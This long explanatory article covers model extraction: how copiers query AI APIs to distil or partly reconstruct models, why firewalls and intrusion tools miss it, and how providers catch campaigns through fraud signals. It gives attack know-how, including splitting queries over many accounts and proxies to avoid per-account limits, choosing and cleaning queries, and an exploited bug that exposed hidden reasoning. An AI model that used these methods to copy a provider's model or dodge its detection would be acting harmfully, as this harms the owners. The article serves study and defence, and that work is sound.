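# Model extraction: how AI models are copied through their outputs without a network breach

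## What a deployed model reveals, and what it means to steal one

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can query it but cannot inspect its internals. The attacker sends inputs to the model, collects the outputs, and uses them to build a substitute or work out facts about the original. Many researchers call this model stealing. The problem exists because companies make money by letting strangers query models whose workings are secret, and every reply reveals a little about the model. *Model Extraction*, an entry in an AI security guide from the American research organisation RAND, rates the difficulty as low to moderate and the consequences as high. The owner can lose intellectual property and revenue, and the attacker gains a private copy on which to test attacks before using them on the original.

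### What the weights are and why they are worth stealing

A trained model is a long calculation with a fixed layout, called its architecture. It takes in numbers that encode the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing anything negative with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. The numbers used in this multiplying and adding are the model's weights, also called parameters. A training program sets them automatically by running examples through the model, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this a very large number of times.

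The resulting file is a list of numbers, though for the largest models it runs to terabytes. Its value comes from what went into making it. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, describes them as the culmination of training data, computing power and algorithmic research. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models that newer ones have replaced. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that the search for a good architecture, training algorithm and settings often costs more than the final training run, and that good training data is also expensive to collect.

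Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimates that it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the GPT-4 generation (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anyone who obtains a finished model for free therefore avoids almost all of the expense.

### What one query brings back

Customers reach a hosted model through an API, the interface that accepts queries from their programs and returns answers. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, contains a typical query. The program sends a short message that names a Claude model, limits the length of the reply and asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reply has one block with a summary of the working, a few lines of Euclid's algorithm, and another with the answer.

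That working is a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model generates on the way to an answer. Customers see less of it than they pay for. Anthropic returns a summary or, by default on its newer models, an empty block, and no setting returns the raw trace. The reply also includes an encrypted copy, which the customer can send back in the next turn but cannot read. OpenAI also hides the reasoning text, but it reports and bills for the number of tokens used, so customers can usually learn a trace's length even when they can't read it. Developers hide traces to make copying harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes them in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as a prime target for copiers, because another model can train on the steps as well as the final answer.

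A language model computes much more than the text it returns. It produces one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 entries. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. Suppose there were only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks one token and moves on to the next step.

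If the API returns only text, the customer sees which tokens the model chose but not how probable they were. Some APIs can also return these probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe now marked as archived, describes an option that returned the logarithm of each chosen token's probability, along with those of up to five likely alternatives. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* announces a similar feature for Gemini models on its cloud platform. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no production service that returned the full logits.

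The outputs of classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, vary in the same way but are simpler. A service that screens X-rays might return only a label ("fracture"), or the label with a probability for every class. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) also describes explanations that mark the regions of the image that most influenced the result. The extra information helps honest customers, who may want to know when a prediction is uncertain, but it also helps copiers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) still made close copies from labels alone, though for some kinds of model they needed up to 100 times as many queries as they did with probabilities.

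Anyone who queries a model can also measure how long each reply takes. Response time is a side channel, which unintentionally leaks information through the way a computer runs rather than through the answer it gives. Power use and electromagnetic emissions are also side channels, but an attacker generally has to get much closer to the hardware to measure them.

### Taking the file and copying the behaviour

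Stealing a model can mean two different acts. In the first, an intruder or insider copies the weights file. By RAND's count, this has happened to a leading model at least once and perhaps twice, and nobody can take back a leaked file. The thief then has the model itself and needs only computing power and the architecture to run it. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

In model extraction, the copier opens an account, asks the model questions and saves the answers, without taking the model file. This produces a collection of question-and-answer pairs, which the copier then uses to train or reconstruct a model called the surrogate. The original model is called the target. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the surrogate's quality depends partly on how many answers the copier could collect and how much computing power is available for training.

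RAND argues that a rival who cannot get the weights file would need all the original ingredients (data, computing power and research) to reproduce the weights. That seems right for the weights but much less so for the model's abilities, because the model's answers can replace much of the data and research. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the cost of copying abilities this way at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument above does not depend on its claim.

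Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it is ordinary practice when the owner consents. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones for customers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a newsletter article, describes the method as an industry standard, used mostly in post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on bulk text. A developer who distils in-house can also use the larger model's internal activations, which outsiders never see. Adversarial distillation, a form of model extraction, is distillation that violates the owner's terms or relies on deceptive access. Whether it legally counts as "theft" is disputed, as a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group, explains.

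Tramèr and colleagues gave the problem its standard definition in 2016. An adversary can query a target model *f* but cannot look inside it, and tries to compute a model that closely matches *f* with as few queries as possible. Some of their attacks solved equations for the unknown weights. With 650 queries in 70 seconds, they copied a small digit-recognition model hosted by Amazon, which they had trained in their own account as a stand-in for a victim's. The copy agreed with the target on every input they tested.

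An extractor tries to use as few queries as possible because queries cost money, take time and may attract attention. The query budget is the number of queries an extractor can make within these limits. The budget hardly matters for simple models. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that nine cents' worth of Amazon queries was enough to extract most classifiers that divide their inputs with a single flat boundary, provided the service had no defence. The budget matters a great deal for large language models, so Carlini and colleagues separately count the tokens an attacker pays for and the time an attack takes when the provider limits the rate of queries.

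### Three results of extraction

An extractor may obtain some or all of the target's parameters, facts about its design, or a surrogate model with similar abilities. People often call all three "stealing the model", but they differ greatly in how hard they are to obtain and what they can be used for.

A surrogate with similar abilities can do the target's job even if it is smaller, has a different architecture and shares none of the target's weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes general extraction, which uses a broad mix of prompts, from targeted extraction of one narrow ability. Someone who wants only a coding assistant, for example, doesn't need to copy the target's ability to write poetry. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers that introduced methods for stealing a model's behaviour, but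 47 of them dealt with image classifiers, so conclusions about language models rest on fewer papers than the total suggests.

Recovering parameters means calculating the target's actual weights. Tramèr and colleagues did this for some simple models, and Jagielski and colleagues did it for two-layer neural networks, but answers alone can't always determine the exact weights. For example, if a unit inside a network replaces negative results with zero, doubling all the weights that feed into it and halving the weight on its output doesn't change what the rest of the network receives. The original and altered networks have different weights but give identical answers to every possible question, so no number of queries can show which one the owner has. From answers alone, an extractor can at most hope to get a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the target on all inputs, which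 for practical purposes is as good as the original file.

Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery of a large language model impractical at billions of parameters, but partial recovery is possible. Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, up to a mathematical transformation that cannot be determined from the models' answers. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

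The same work also confirmed that the two models have hidden dimensions (the width of the internal signal that the final layer reads) of 1,024 and 2,048. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, the team found the exact width for under $200 but did not extract the layer itself. Knowing the width doesn't give a competitor a working model, but it reveals something the owner chose to withhold, since width often goes along with total size. It can also make a later attack easier. Oliynyk and colleagues list training settings as another possible target of extraction.

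### Accuracy and fidelity

A copier who has built a surrogate needs to know how good it is, and there are two ways to measure that. Accuracy is the share of test questions that the surrogate gets right. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, whether or not that answer is right. In symbols, for a surrogate *s*, a target *t* and *N* questions *x* with correct answers *y*:

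accuracy = (number of questions where *s*(*x*) = *y*) / *N*

fidelity = (number of questions where *s*(*x*) = *t*(*x*)) / *N*

Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions and the target gets the last two wrong. Two surrogates take the same test.

| Model | Wrong on questions | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9 and 10 | 80% | – |
| Surrogate A | 9 and 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Surrogate B | 1 and 2 | 80% | 60% |

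Surrogate A has copied the target's mistakes. Surrogate B scores just as well on the test but disagrees with the target on four questions: the two that B gets wrong and the two that the target gets wrong. A third surrogate with a perfect score would have a fidelity of only 80%. Accuracy and fidelity therefore always conflict, because every target is imperfect.

Whether a copy needs to be accurate or faithful to the original depends on what the copier wants. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, which has an economic motive, from reconnaissance, which prepares for another attack. A thief who plans to sell a rival service would be happy with a perfectly accurate copy. An attacker who wants to get malicious files past a malware detector needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the detector, because a trick that works on the copy will then probably work on the original.

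The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" to mean agreement with the target, which later papers call fidelity. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. A surrogate may match the target on typical inputs and diverge on unusual ones, so Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement on both ordinary test data and inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possibilities. For open-ended text, counting exact matches is not enough, because two answers can agree in substance and differ in every word.

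Surrogates with high fidelity can also disagree with one another about many individuals. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied classifiers trained on US census data, then generated thousands of near-identical variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off a small share of its units. For predictions of whether a person earns more than $50,000, fidelity stayed above 91% with one extraction method and mostly above 85% with the other. Yet even with very few units switched off, between 20% and 74% of people received a different prediction from at least one variant.

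That range is less alarming than it sounds, because a single differing variant among thousands is enough to count. The largest disagreement between any one variant and the reference model, a more informative measure, was 8% to 10% on the same task. These variants all came from one extracted surrogate, and separate extractions might differ more. Two firms that copied the same lender's credit model and measured the same fidelity could still reject different applicants.

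## Why intrusion defences report no breach

Organisations use intrusion defences to look for unauthorised entry, malicious code and stolen files. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA, NCSC-UK and their partners, describes a typical break-in. The hackers scanned for servers with known flaws, tried passwords across many accounts on Microsoft Exchange mail servers, installed VPN software to get back in later, and ran scripts that copied out emails and login details. These steps leave traces that intrusion defences can find, and the agencies published a file of these traces for other organisations to load into their own tools.

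A copier who uses the API doesn't break into the network, so intrusion defences have no breach to report. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes an attacker who sends inputs and sees predictions, as every customer does. *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google regards extraction as theft through legitimate access routes such as APIs, rather than through network intrusions. In *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), Google said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hacking groups, but frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world.

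### One query, layer by layer

In a prompt that Anthropic gives as typical of extraction traffic, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete reasoning. A copier could send this prompt from a paid account, and a real analyst might send the same one.

The query first reaches the firewall, which checks the addresses, port and protocol of each connection and blocks those that break its rules. It would raise an alarm if an outside computer tried to reach an internal database. The API exists to accept outside connections, so the firewall lets this one through. Some firewalls also search web requests for code that could make a server run commands, but this prompt is plain English. A firewall can also refuse connections from particular countries. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, but copiers there can connect through proxies, which forward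 their requests from another country.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering the query and the answer in transit. It produces a warning when a server's certificate, the file that proves its identity, is invalid. The copier is one of the two parties to the connection, so the encryption works properly and delivers the answer intact. It also stops monitoring tools along the route from reading the query, unless the provider decrypts the traffic first.

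Next, the login system checks the API key, a secret string that identifies the account, and the account's permissions. Repeated failed logins would set off an alarm, as would a request for a model the account may not use. The hackers in the agencies' advisory were guessing passwords, which produces many failed logins. The copier has a valid key, so its logins succeed.

A signature-based intrusion detection system compares traffic with a library of known attacks, such as the sequence of bytes that exploits a particular software flaw. An extraction prompt doesn't attack the software, so it matches none of them. The provider could add the wording of known extraction prompts to the library, but copiers can reword them with almost no effort, and the system would also flag similar prompts from honest analysts.

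Anomaly-based detection compares activity with a record of what is normal and flags departures. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who published an influential model of this approach in 1987, assumed that people who exploit a system use it abnormally. This is only sometimes true of extraction. A million queries from one account will stand out, but if the copier spreads them over enough accounts, each account can look average. Measuring connections and bytes per account then reveals little. AI developers have built separate detectors that reveal more by comparing the content of queries across accounts.

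Endpoint monitoring inspects running programs, memory and files on the provider's own computers, and raises an alarm if, for example, an unfamiliar program starts reading stored passwords. The model server answers the copier by running the same program it runs for everyone else. Training the surrogate takes a lot of computing, but the copier does that on other machines.

Data-loss prevention tools typically scan outgoing traffic for card numbers, confidential documents, very large uploads, or the digital fingerprints of protected files. A security team can fingerprint the weights file and block any attempt to send it out, but it can't do the same for the model's answers, because the model writes new ones for each query and the company's business is to send them to customers.

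The last layer is central log analysis, which gathers records from the other tools and searches them for suspicious combinations, such as twenty failed logins followed by a success and a large download. The records of this query show a permitted connection, a valid key, a normal process and a small outgoing message. To raise an alarm, the system would need a rule about customer behaviour, based on payment details, sign-up information and the text of prompts. An organisation may keep that data in its billing and product systems and never send it to the security team.

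A public catalogue of defences has the same gap. D3FEND, which the American research organisation MITRE maintains with NSA funding, links attacks to the files, processes or traffic they touch, which it calls "artifacts", and so to the defences that monitor those things. Its entry for model extraction, *Extract AI Model*, has no artifacts "(yet)". A security team that plans its monitoring from D3FEND therefore won't learn what to monitor for this attack, though an unfinished entry is only weak evidence that no defence could exist.

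### The size of what leaves

A stolen weights file is far larger than a collection of answers. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has a 1-terabyte weights file. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than two hours at full speed, and a model server has few ordinary reasons to send that much data to an unfamiliar address.

Now suppose a copier collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A token of English text averages about four characters, which take up four bytes, so the answers come to

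1,000,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 4 gigabytes,

or 1/250 of the file. The copier spreads the work over 1,000 accounts and 30 days.

| | All accounts, 30 days | One account, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000,000 | about 33 |
| Text returned | 4 gigabytes | about 130 kilobytes |

Someone who uses a chatbot for work could easily send 33 messages in a day, and 130 kilobytes is much less than a typical phone photograph. A thief sending out the weights file at the combined rate of the copier's 1,000 accounts would need more than 20 years.

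The example's total of one billion tokens is realistic. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account over the whole period. But it attributes 3.4 million of those exchanges to a campaign that used hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

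The saving in bytes also shrinks when answers are long, as they often are in programming work. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would come to 640 gigabytes, close to the size of the weights file in the example. But that is only about 27 megabytes per account, so an alarm for large transfers would still be a poor way to detect the extraction.

Even a terabyte-sized transfer goes unnoticed if nobody is watching for it. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes a test in which staff of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, broke into two organisations. One security team isolated the affected computers within minutes, but the other never noticed the intrusion, even though its tools were meant to find intrusions of that kind. Better monitoring of the usual sort would fix that problem, but it would do little about extraction,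 which involves no network breach.

### Access control and inference control

All these layers serve access control, which determines who may do what. A typical rule takes an account, a resource and an action, and returns yes or no. It doesn't cover what someone could infer by combining many permitted answers. Preventing such inference is called inference control, and researchers were studying it decades before anyone sold access to a language model.

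The early work concerned statistical databases, which answer questions about groups while keeping individual records secret. For example, a payroll database covering 100 employees might give the total salary of any group of 10 to 90 people but refuse questions about smaller or larger groups. If only one of the company's 20 engineers is a woman, a user can ask for the total salary of all engineers (£1,000,000) and of the male engineers (£930,000), then subtract to find that she earns £70,000. The database would refuse a direct question about her, but it allows both of these because they cover 20 and 19 people.

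Researchers call the group of male engineers a tracker, a permitted group that lets the user work out a forbidden answer. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that a single well-chosen group can be enough to answer every forbidden question. Suppose half the staff work in the northern office. To find the director's salary, the user asks for the total salary of "the director or anyone in the north", and then of "the director or anyone not in the north". Together these totals count the director's salary twice and everyone else's once. The user then adds the totals for the two halves of the staff to get the whole payroll, and subtracts it to leave the director's salary. A stricter minimum group size doesn't help much, because the method can still work when the minimum is a quarter of the database.

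Making the answers slightly wrong can fail to protect the data behind them. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003 for a database that holds one yes-or-no secret for each of *n* people. The attacker asks how many people in a chosen group have "yes" as their secret. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of *n*, an attacker who asks about random groups can efficiently calculate nearly all the secrets. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than *n*. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so shifting each count by two or three would protect almost nobody.

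The defender can therefore make answers less accurate or allow fewer of them, and a model's owner can do the same against extraction. A copier who gets only labels can need many more queries than one who also gets probabilities. In both settings, limits on the number of questions depend on knowing who is asking. If two employees each ask one of the payroll questions and share the answers, neither has a suspicious history. A copier with 1,000 accounts can split queries among them in the same way.

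Extraction is harder to prevent than the database problem in one important respect. Someone who studies a payroll database wants totals and averages, while the secret is each person's salary. Random errors can hide one person's salary without changing the average much, and a later technique, differential privacy, makes that protection a mathematical guarantee. An AI company's customers pay for good answers, and the copier wants to train on those same answers, so any change that makes them less useful for training is likely to make them worse for customers too. Reasoning traces are a partial exception, because many customers can manage without the full text.

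### How much of this is invisible

The single query above passes every check, but a large extraction campaign also needs accounts, payments and connections. These leave traces that security and fraud teams know how to look for.

Anthropic traced the campaigns it reported through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In one campaign, groups of accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic with identical patterns and coordinated timing. Much of this evidence would be familiar to a bank's fraud team. Anthropic also found a reseller whose proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The mixing made extraction harder to detect, but so many fraudulent accounts are themselves conspicuous.

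The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar checks, advising AI companies to compare each account's usage with its subscription and to look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum and for traffic on the scale of a large business. The agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers. These checks can reveal such sharing because a whole team's use of a subscription priced for one person will look unusual, whatever the team asks.

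Semafor reports that OpenAI combines machine learning with human review. The warning signs it looks for include users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. When it finds a coordinated group, it bans the whole network. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology article, puts the total at thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. These bans show that OpenAI detects a good deal of coordinated activity, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many accounts escaped. The total also doesn't show how many banned users were innocent.

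Some cases also involve an intrusion or a software flaw. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes criminals who hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victims with bills of more than $100,000 in a day. The article is about resale, not extraction, but a copier who bought such access would be using stolen credentials. The hijacked customer may well notice the intrusion before the model's owner does. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that copiers in a July 2026 campaign against OpenAI exploited a bug that let them recover encrypted reasoning in plain text. Software security teams can find and fix such bugs, as OpenAI did, although according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, nobody had broken its encryption or compromised a database.

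### What better monitoring can and cannot fix

A provider can't tell from a single query, however closely it looks, whether a customer is copying its model. The Frontier Model Forum lists common extraction methods and notes that each also has benign uses. A copier may ask a model to write out its reasoning, criticise someone else's reasoning or explain how it would grade an answer, but a student, an editor or a company testing its own chatbot may ask for the same things. Extraction differs from these uses in what the customer later does with the answer, which happens on a computer the provider can't inspect.

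Unlike large models, simple classifiers such as those in the Amazon experiments take very few queries to copy. The copier can use one real account and payment card and finish in an afternoon, so there is no network of false accounts to find. The fraud signals that exposed the campaigns against Anthropic would therefore be of little use to, for example, a lender that offers a simple credit-scoring model through an API.

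A single provider also sees only part of a campaign that is spread across several companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe copiers who divide requests among AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch routes automatically when one is blocked. Some resellers remove or disguise the details that identify users. The agencies want companies to compare their records, which would let them see more of a campaign but can't restore details that a reseller has already removed.

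Extraction also goes unnoticed because providers don't look for it. A provider already holds its customers' payment details, sign-up records and usage figures, and it can choose to keep the kind of request data that Anthropic used. If its security team reads only the alarms from intrusion defences, nobody may notice that hundreds of accounts share a card and send similar prompts at the same times. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* sensibly treats protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns as separate tasks. The second task is largely fraud investigation, which a provider can start with the records it already has.

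## Copying abilities by training on the answers

Copiers usually turn a model's answers into a working model by distillation. The copier chooses queries, collects the target's answers, cleans them, trains the surrogate on them, and compares the surrogate with the target. Papers on distillation usually call the target the teacher and the surrogate the student.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested a very simple version of this method with 10,000 prompts: 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. The target, Qwen3-14B, answered each prompt once. It is an open model with 14 billion parameters and stood in for a commercial one. The surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model half the target's size. Jiang skipped the cleaning step and trained the surrogate on the full set of answers three times. It then scored 67.8% on MATH-500, a set of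 500 competition problems, and 91.5% on a programming test. Jiang notes that a few thousand queries to a commercial model cost tens of dollars.

### The training objective

During training, a program feeds the surrogate a question and the first part of the target's answer, then looks up the probability that the surrogate gives to the target's actual next token. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of this probability. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the total is

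loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

where *p* is the surrogate's probability. This is called next-token cross-entropy. If the surrogate gives the target's token a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. At 67% it is 0.40, and at 100% it is zero. The program averages the loss over all the question-and-answer pairs and shifts the surrogate's weights to reduce it. Developers train language models on ordinary text with the same objective, so the copier needs no special software.

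A copier who can see the target's full probabilities can use a better objective, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions:

*D* = sum over all tokens *v* of *q*(*v*) × log(*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*))

Here *q* is the target's probability for a token and *p* is the surrogate's. The divergence is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized this kind of matching in 2015 under the name "knowledge distillation".

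Suppose the target gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and an untrained surrogate gives each of them a third. A training step that uses the full probabilities moves the surrogate toward the target: it raises the score for the first token, lowers the second a little and lowers the third more. A step that uses only the text depends on which token the target sampled. The target samples the third token 9% of the time, and the step then raises the surrogate's score for the least likely token and lowers its score for the most likely one.

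Over many samples these steps average out to the same correction, but training on text is much noisier. The copier would have to repeat the query roughly 450 times to estimate the 24% to within about two percentage points from text alone, while a single reply with full probabilities includes the number. The probabilities of the wrong answers are also informative. If a classifier rates an X-ray 70% "fracture", 25% "old injury" and 5% "healthy", the copier learns which conditions look alike as well as which one is most likely.

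People who copy large language models mostly have to train on text alone. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that commercial APIs don't return what knowledge distillation in the strict sense requires, and suggests "synthetic data" as a better name for training on API answers. Even with full probabilities, the surrogate may split words into different tokens from the target, in which case the two models' lists of probabilities don't line up, whereas text can be used to train any surrogate.

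### Choosing the queries

The easiest source of queries is existing data. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) copied image classifiers by sending them photographs from large public collections, including many photographs unrelated to the target's subject. They didn't need to know the target's training data, and they copied a commercial image-analysis service for about $30.

In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied language models by sending them random strings of words and training surrogates on the answers. On a reading test where the target scored about 91 out of 100, a surrogate trained on its answers to nonsense scored about 79, and one trained on its answers about real Wikipedia paragraphs scored about 86. The surrogate began as a pretrained language model that already handled English well, so it only had to learn the task from the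 answers. Nonsense is unlikely to work so well against a modern chatbot, which may reply that it doesn't understand.

Copiers can also have a model write the queries. For Alpaca, a 2023 chat model, researchers at Stanford gave an OpenAI model 175 hand-written examples and had it generate 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. However, a model left to invent queries tends to produce many that are alike.

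In active learning, the copier chooses each query according to what the surrogate still gets wrong. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone whose income is above a secret cut-off between £0 and £100,000, and the copier wants to find it to the nearest £100. Testing every £100 would take about 1,000 queries. Starting at £50,000 and halving the remaining range each time takes only ten. This is why Chandrasekaran and colleagues could extract simple classifiers for a few cents.

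A large language model has no single cut-off to search for, but copiers can still avoid wasting queries on what the surrogate can already do. For example, in *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,000 questions, removed those that two Qwen models could already answer, and chose 1,000 of the rest to cover many subjects, favoring long reasoning traces. Good questions are now a bottleneck, and Nathan Lambert, the researcher behind Interconnects, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that prompts are often harder to obtain than answers.

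### Cleaning the answers

A copier can discard duplicates, refusals and incomplete answers. For maths and programming, the copier can also use software to check the answers and discard the wrong ones. If the copier doesn't remove the target's references to itself, the surrogate learns those too. Lambert says this is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude.

Choosing answers that suit the surrogate also helps. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) collected several solutions to each problem from models behind APIs and kept the one to which the surrogate already gave the highest average probability per token. This added about four points on average across the paper's tests. The gain may be because a small model learns more from steps close to its own way of working than from a more sophisticated solution it can't follow.

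A more elaborate technique weights each answer by how much it seems to improve the surrogate on a separate set of test problems. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Distillation Game* to get around owners who deliberately spoil their models' answers. On unspoiled answers it did slightly worse than equal weights (56% against 58% on primary-school maths problems), so copiers have little reason to use it unless the owner spoils the answers.

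### How much data is enough

The *s1* experiment is the best-known case of copying with very little data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces for 1,000 selected questions, collected from a Google Gemini model that still displayed its reasoning. The surrogate's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 27% to 50%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 questions gave 53%, and training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave 37%. The contest has only 30 problems, so 53% is one more correct answer than 50%, and 37% is four fewer. The experiment is good evidence that a thousand traces can be enough, but much weaker evidence about how best to choose them.

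Qwen2.5-32B had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, which a thousand examples could hardly have taught it from scratch. The traces mainly taught it to reason at length and check its work before answering.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 800 times as many examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe training smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning. DeepSeek generated the samples with the help of its own R1 model, so this was ordinary distillation by the model's owner. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that about 4 billion tokens of text were needed to distil R1, or some 5,000 per sample.

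The DeepSeek team also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47% on AIME 2024, while the same base model trained on R1's samples scored 72.6%.

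A more recent experiment seems to contradict this. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of models by each method on the same maths questions, and reinforcement learning worked better in almost every case. The most likely reason is the teacher, which was usually a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself learned from those questions. R1 has 671 billion parameters and could solve many problems that the small Qwen model would rarely solve by trial and error. Someone copying a leading commercial model is in a position more like DeepSeek's, with a teacher much more capable than the model being trained.

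Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results, though Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to test this only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. They explain the result with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Cross-entropy becomes very large when the surrogate gives almost no probability to something the target wrote. Training therefore spreads the surrogate's probability over many kinds of solution, including some that it carries out badly. Its first attempt improves only moderately, but a large batch of attempts is more likely to include a correct solution. Reinforcement learning can then find the correct solutions and make them common.

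Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on the reasoning text of three closed commercial models and tested it on GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
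| GPT-5.4 mini reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The untrained model scored below 1% on primary-school arithmetic, probably because it was continuing the text instead of answering the question. Part of the large gain in the first column is therefore the surrogate learning to use abilities it already had. On the harder test, including the reasoning text raised scores by one to five points over training on final answers alone. In another experiment in the same study, the same surrogate reached 58% on GSM8K with traces from an open model of just 7 billion parameters. Training on a small target that reveals all of its reasoning can work at least as well as training on a much stronger one that reveals less.

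In theory, extra data brings diminishing returns. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, derive a limit on how much worse a surrogate can do on new queries than on its training queries. If the answers are independent, the limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

### What limits the copy

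**The surrogate's starting point.** Training on the answers improves an existing model, and a small or weak one can learn only so much from them. Epoch AI compares the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The last column gives scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
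| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly keeps up on MATH but falls far behind on GPQA, which requires knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. DeepSeek built its two smallest surrogates from Qwen models that specialise in mathematics, which probably inflates their MATH scores. Someone who tested only on MATH would greatly overestimate the copy. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a surrogate a hundred times smaller than its target could keep the same broad abilities.

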